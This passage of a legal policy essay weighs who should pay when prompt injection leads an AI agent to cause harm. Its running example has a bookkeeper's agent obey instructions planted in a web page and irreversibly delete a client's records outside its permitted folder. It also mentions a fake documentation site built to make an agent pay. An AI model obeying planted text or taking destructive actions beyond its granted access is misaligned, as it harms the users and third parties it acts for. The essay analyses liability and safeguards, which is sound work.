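2. **The page.** Deleting records does not help to summarise an article, so the chain is broken and the deletion counts as drift. The bookkeeper is not liable, and the developer faces strict product liability.
3. **The tool.** The file tool is a simple instrument with a defect, so ordinary product rules apply to its author. The bookkeeper's setting also shows that she had not permitted the deletion.
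4. **The missing question.** The deletion was irreversible and harmed somebody else, so the assistant should have asked first. That failure belongs to the assistant maker.

The result seems fair, but it is odd for the standard of liability to depend on how cleverly a criminal worded a web page. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found made payment look like part of the job. If an agent paid, its log would show an unbroken chain from the user's goal to the payment, so Yao's test would treat the payment as a badly chosen means and not as drift. The developer would then no longer be strictly liable, but would be liable for failing to restrict payments.

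The comparison with a frolic is also strained. A driver on a frolic pursues his own ends, whereas an agent that follows injected instructions is more like a clerk who acts on a forged memo from the boss. A court might well hold the employer liable for that clerk's mistake.

Yao's framework is more useful for finding the faulty step than for dividing liability. Yao mostly refers to "the developer or deployer", although the discussion of Davos adds the tool provider. The court would still have to use the usual rules on comparative fault to divide liability for the client's $20,000 among the model developer, the assistant maker and the tool author.

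Companies could reduce their exposure to liability by meeting what Yao calls the Reasonable Agent standard. An agent would have to confirm high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it was still doing the user's task, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can check whether a product has these features without understanding the model's internals. If a company kept poor records, the court could assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case. In injection cases, the records should include the text of every page the agent read, which Yao's list does not expressly mention. Without that text, an agent that followed a planted instruction would seem to have drifted from its task on its own.

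The strongest objection is that people stop reading confirmation requests. Yao accepts that this needs testing, and would limit the requests to high-risk steps. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode could bear more of the blame, but the company would still be liable for some of what the agent then did.

### Whether ordinary tort law can cope

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that targeted changes to tort law would be enough to deal with agents, without an overhaul. Herbosch thinks that AI mostly resembles other products economically, though many scholars assume it is too unpredictable for the existing rules. In Herbosch's view, the special difficulties arise with very complex or opaque systems and with those that bring large benefits to people other than their makers and users.

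On this view, the bookkeeper's client would sue the tool author over an ordinary defect, along with any other company whose carelessness contributed to the harm. Each company would have a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from those who have no say in its use, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know AI is involved. The bookkeeper's client falls in the second group, since it was the bookkeeper who chose to use an agent.

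Critics reply that victims will fail to prove causation because nobody can trace what caused a model's decision. Herbosch answers that courts already face this problem in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped. Some US courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery, and the same approach could help victims of injection. If the missing filters would have stopped only 19% of successful attacks, as in one of Anthropic's tests, a claim would normally fail, but a court that compensated for lost chances could award the client 19% of $20,000, or $3,800.

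Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, but this would probably help less. Models from many companies follow planted instructions, which suggests a weakness in the general design rather than a bad batch of data.

Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence to strict liability, also works within existing law. He imagines a university that carelessly adapts a company's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and doubts that any court would make the company pay for the resulting mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model developer should not be liable for harm that occurs because someone else left a check out of a file tool. It would be liable only if its own training, testing or monitoring had been careless.

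Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that a developer would bear all the costs of a useful product but receive only part of the benefits. An assistant maker might then stop its agent from opening unfamiliar websites, even if this did the public more harm than good. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to disable a particular ability, and that a subsidy precise enough to remove it would be very hard to run.

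If every company was careful, the client gets nothing. Ramakrishnan accepts this so that the public can keep the benefits. He adds that strict liability is a weak deterrent against damage too large for a company to pay for. A company worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage to a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. Under a negligence rule, extra care might save it from liability altogether.

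### Treating the user as an employer

In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) start from the relationship between a principal and the agent who acts for them. A principal can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or supervising it badly. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the stakes. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

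The bookkeeper was hardly careless in asking for a summary. But employers are also vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs at work, even if they chose and supervised the employee well. If a court applied that rule to her, she could owe the client the full $20,000. Users would then choose and watch their agents more carefully, or stop using them.

Gabison and Xian acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a principal and an agent must both consent to the relationship and an AI system cannot. Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that vicarious liability makes the court ask whether the agent behaved wrongly, when it should ask whether the company did. A model might question a deceiver as carefully as a reasonable person would and still fall for a trick that its developer would have caught if it had installed monitoring. Vicarious liability does, however, let the client sue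 somebody who chose the agent and profited from it. The bookkeeper could also insure herself, and Yao notes that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks what should happen if an AI system harms a third party in a way its user could not have foreseen, using prompt injection as his example. He asks whether no one is to blame if the user is not to blame and nobody can sue the developer.

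The bookkeeper should not have to pay, because she had set a limit and had no reason to think it didn't work. But foreseeability alone is a poor test, since any business can now read that agents sometimes follow instructions in web pages. A fairer test is what the user could have done about the risk. A user who ignored a specific warning, or gave the agent access it didn't need, could have reduced that risk.

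Ball himself prefers contracts. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial customer, so an AI company might cover a florist's losses more generously than a hospital's. Companies that took part would be immune from tort claims. They would have to price the risks of their products, and could compete by offering better cover.

A reader commenting on the essay points out that an injured stranger has signed no contract and a developer can invest in safety far more easily than the stranger can. Ball does suggest that the contracts could provide for third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. The bookkeeper's client, who had no part in the negotiation, would then depend on those minimum terms.

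### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost. The attacker could have avoided the loss at no cost by not planting the instruction, but the client can't find him. Gabison and Xian think the argument favours holding AI providers liable rather than users, who may be unable to recognise or fix a defect.

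Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same assistant and the same faulty file tool. Each year ten of them suffer an attack that costs somebody $20,000, for a total loss of $200,000. Files outside the permitted folder account for $140,000 of this. The figures in the table are invented, and each precaution is considered on its own.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
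| Enforce the folder limit | Tool author | $2,000 | $140,000 |
| Ask before deleting anything | Assistant maker | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Train the model further against planted instructions | Model developer | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Watch every step the agent takes | All 10,000 users | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The faulty tool's author should clearly be liable for the harm, because one small repair enforces the limit for everyone who installs the tool, however the attacker words the instruction. The repairs to Anthropic's Git server were also routine.

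The model's tendency to follow injected instructions is harder to deal with, because nobody can fix it completely. After the tool author's fix, $60,000 of losses remain, all inside the permitted folder. If confirmation stops 80% of them, it prevents $48,000 of loss for $20,000, so the assistant maker should add it as well. The extra training would cost more than it saved in one product, but it would pay for itself if the same model ran in more than 50 similar products.

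Sometimes the deployer is in the best position to limit an agent's powers, because only the deployer knows which powers a particular job requires. Cline, for example, knew that its bot only had to sort issues. An assistant maker such as Anthropic can choose safe defaults for everybody, but it cannot know what every customer's bot is for.

Courts will rarely have figures like those in the table. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing the loss on the party best able to compare the costs and act on the result, so that the court need not compare them itself. A harder problem is that the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply may have no money to pay for it. This could happen if the bookkeeper had installed a file tool written by a hobbyist.

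### Compensation without fault, and immunity for audited companies

A compensation fund would pay the client without anyone having to prove fault. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits the protection from lawsuits that accompanied it with reviving the vaccine market. In the example above, a levy of $20 a year on each of the 10,000 businesses would cover the $200,000 of losses, before administrative costs.

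A flat levy would give the tool author no reason to add the missing check. Yao raises the same problem with insurance and suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards than for those without. A fund could vary its levy in the same way, or pay the client first and then sue the careless company. The fund would also have to guard against fraud, since people could plant instructions for their own agents to find.

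Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment. But he doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI. A business that loses its records to an ordinary virus needs the money as much as the bookkeeper's client does.

Ball also considers giving companies immunity, or firm limits on liability, if they accept supervision by a regulator. An alternative is to protect companies that follow the industry's best practices, which audits could verify. If every company in the bookkeeper's case qualified, the client would bear the whole $20,000.

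Companies would have a strong incentive to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it, and attackers would keep improving. For example, an audit of Opus 5 that used only the weaker of Anthropic's two attacking programs would have been badly misleading. Regulators could respond by updating the tests and by requiring limits on deletion and payment that apply even when an injection succeeds.

Ramakrishnan would penalise companies that avoid audits. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injured somebody and had not hired competent, independent auditors to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors and officers could be personally liable. Victims would keep their right to sue, and companies would still have a reason to let auditors in. Independent auditors may be hard to find, though. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees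 of the leading AI companies founded many of the main testing organisations, which still depend on those companies for access to models.
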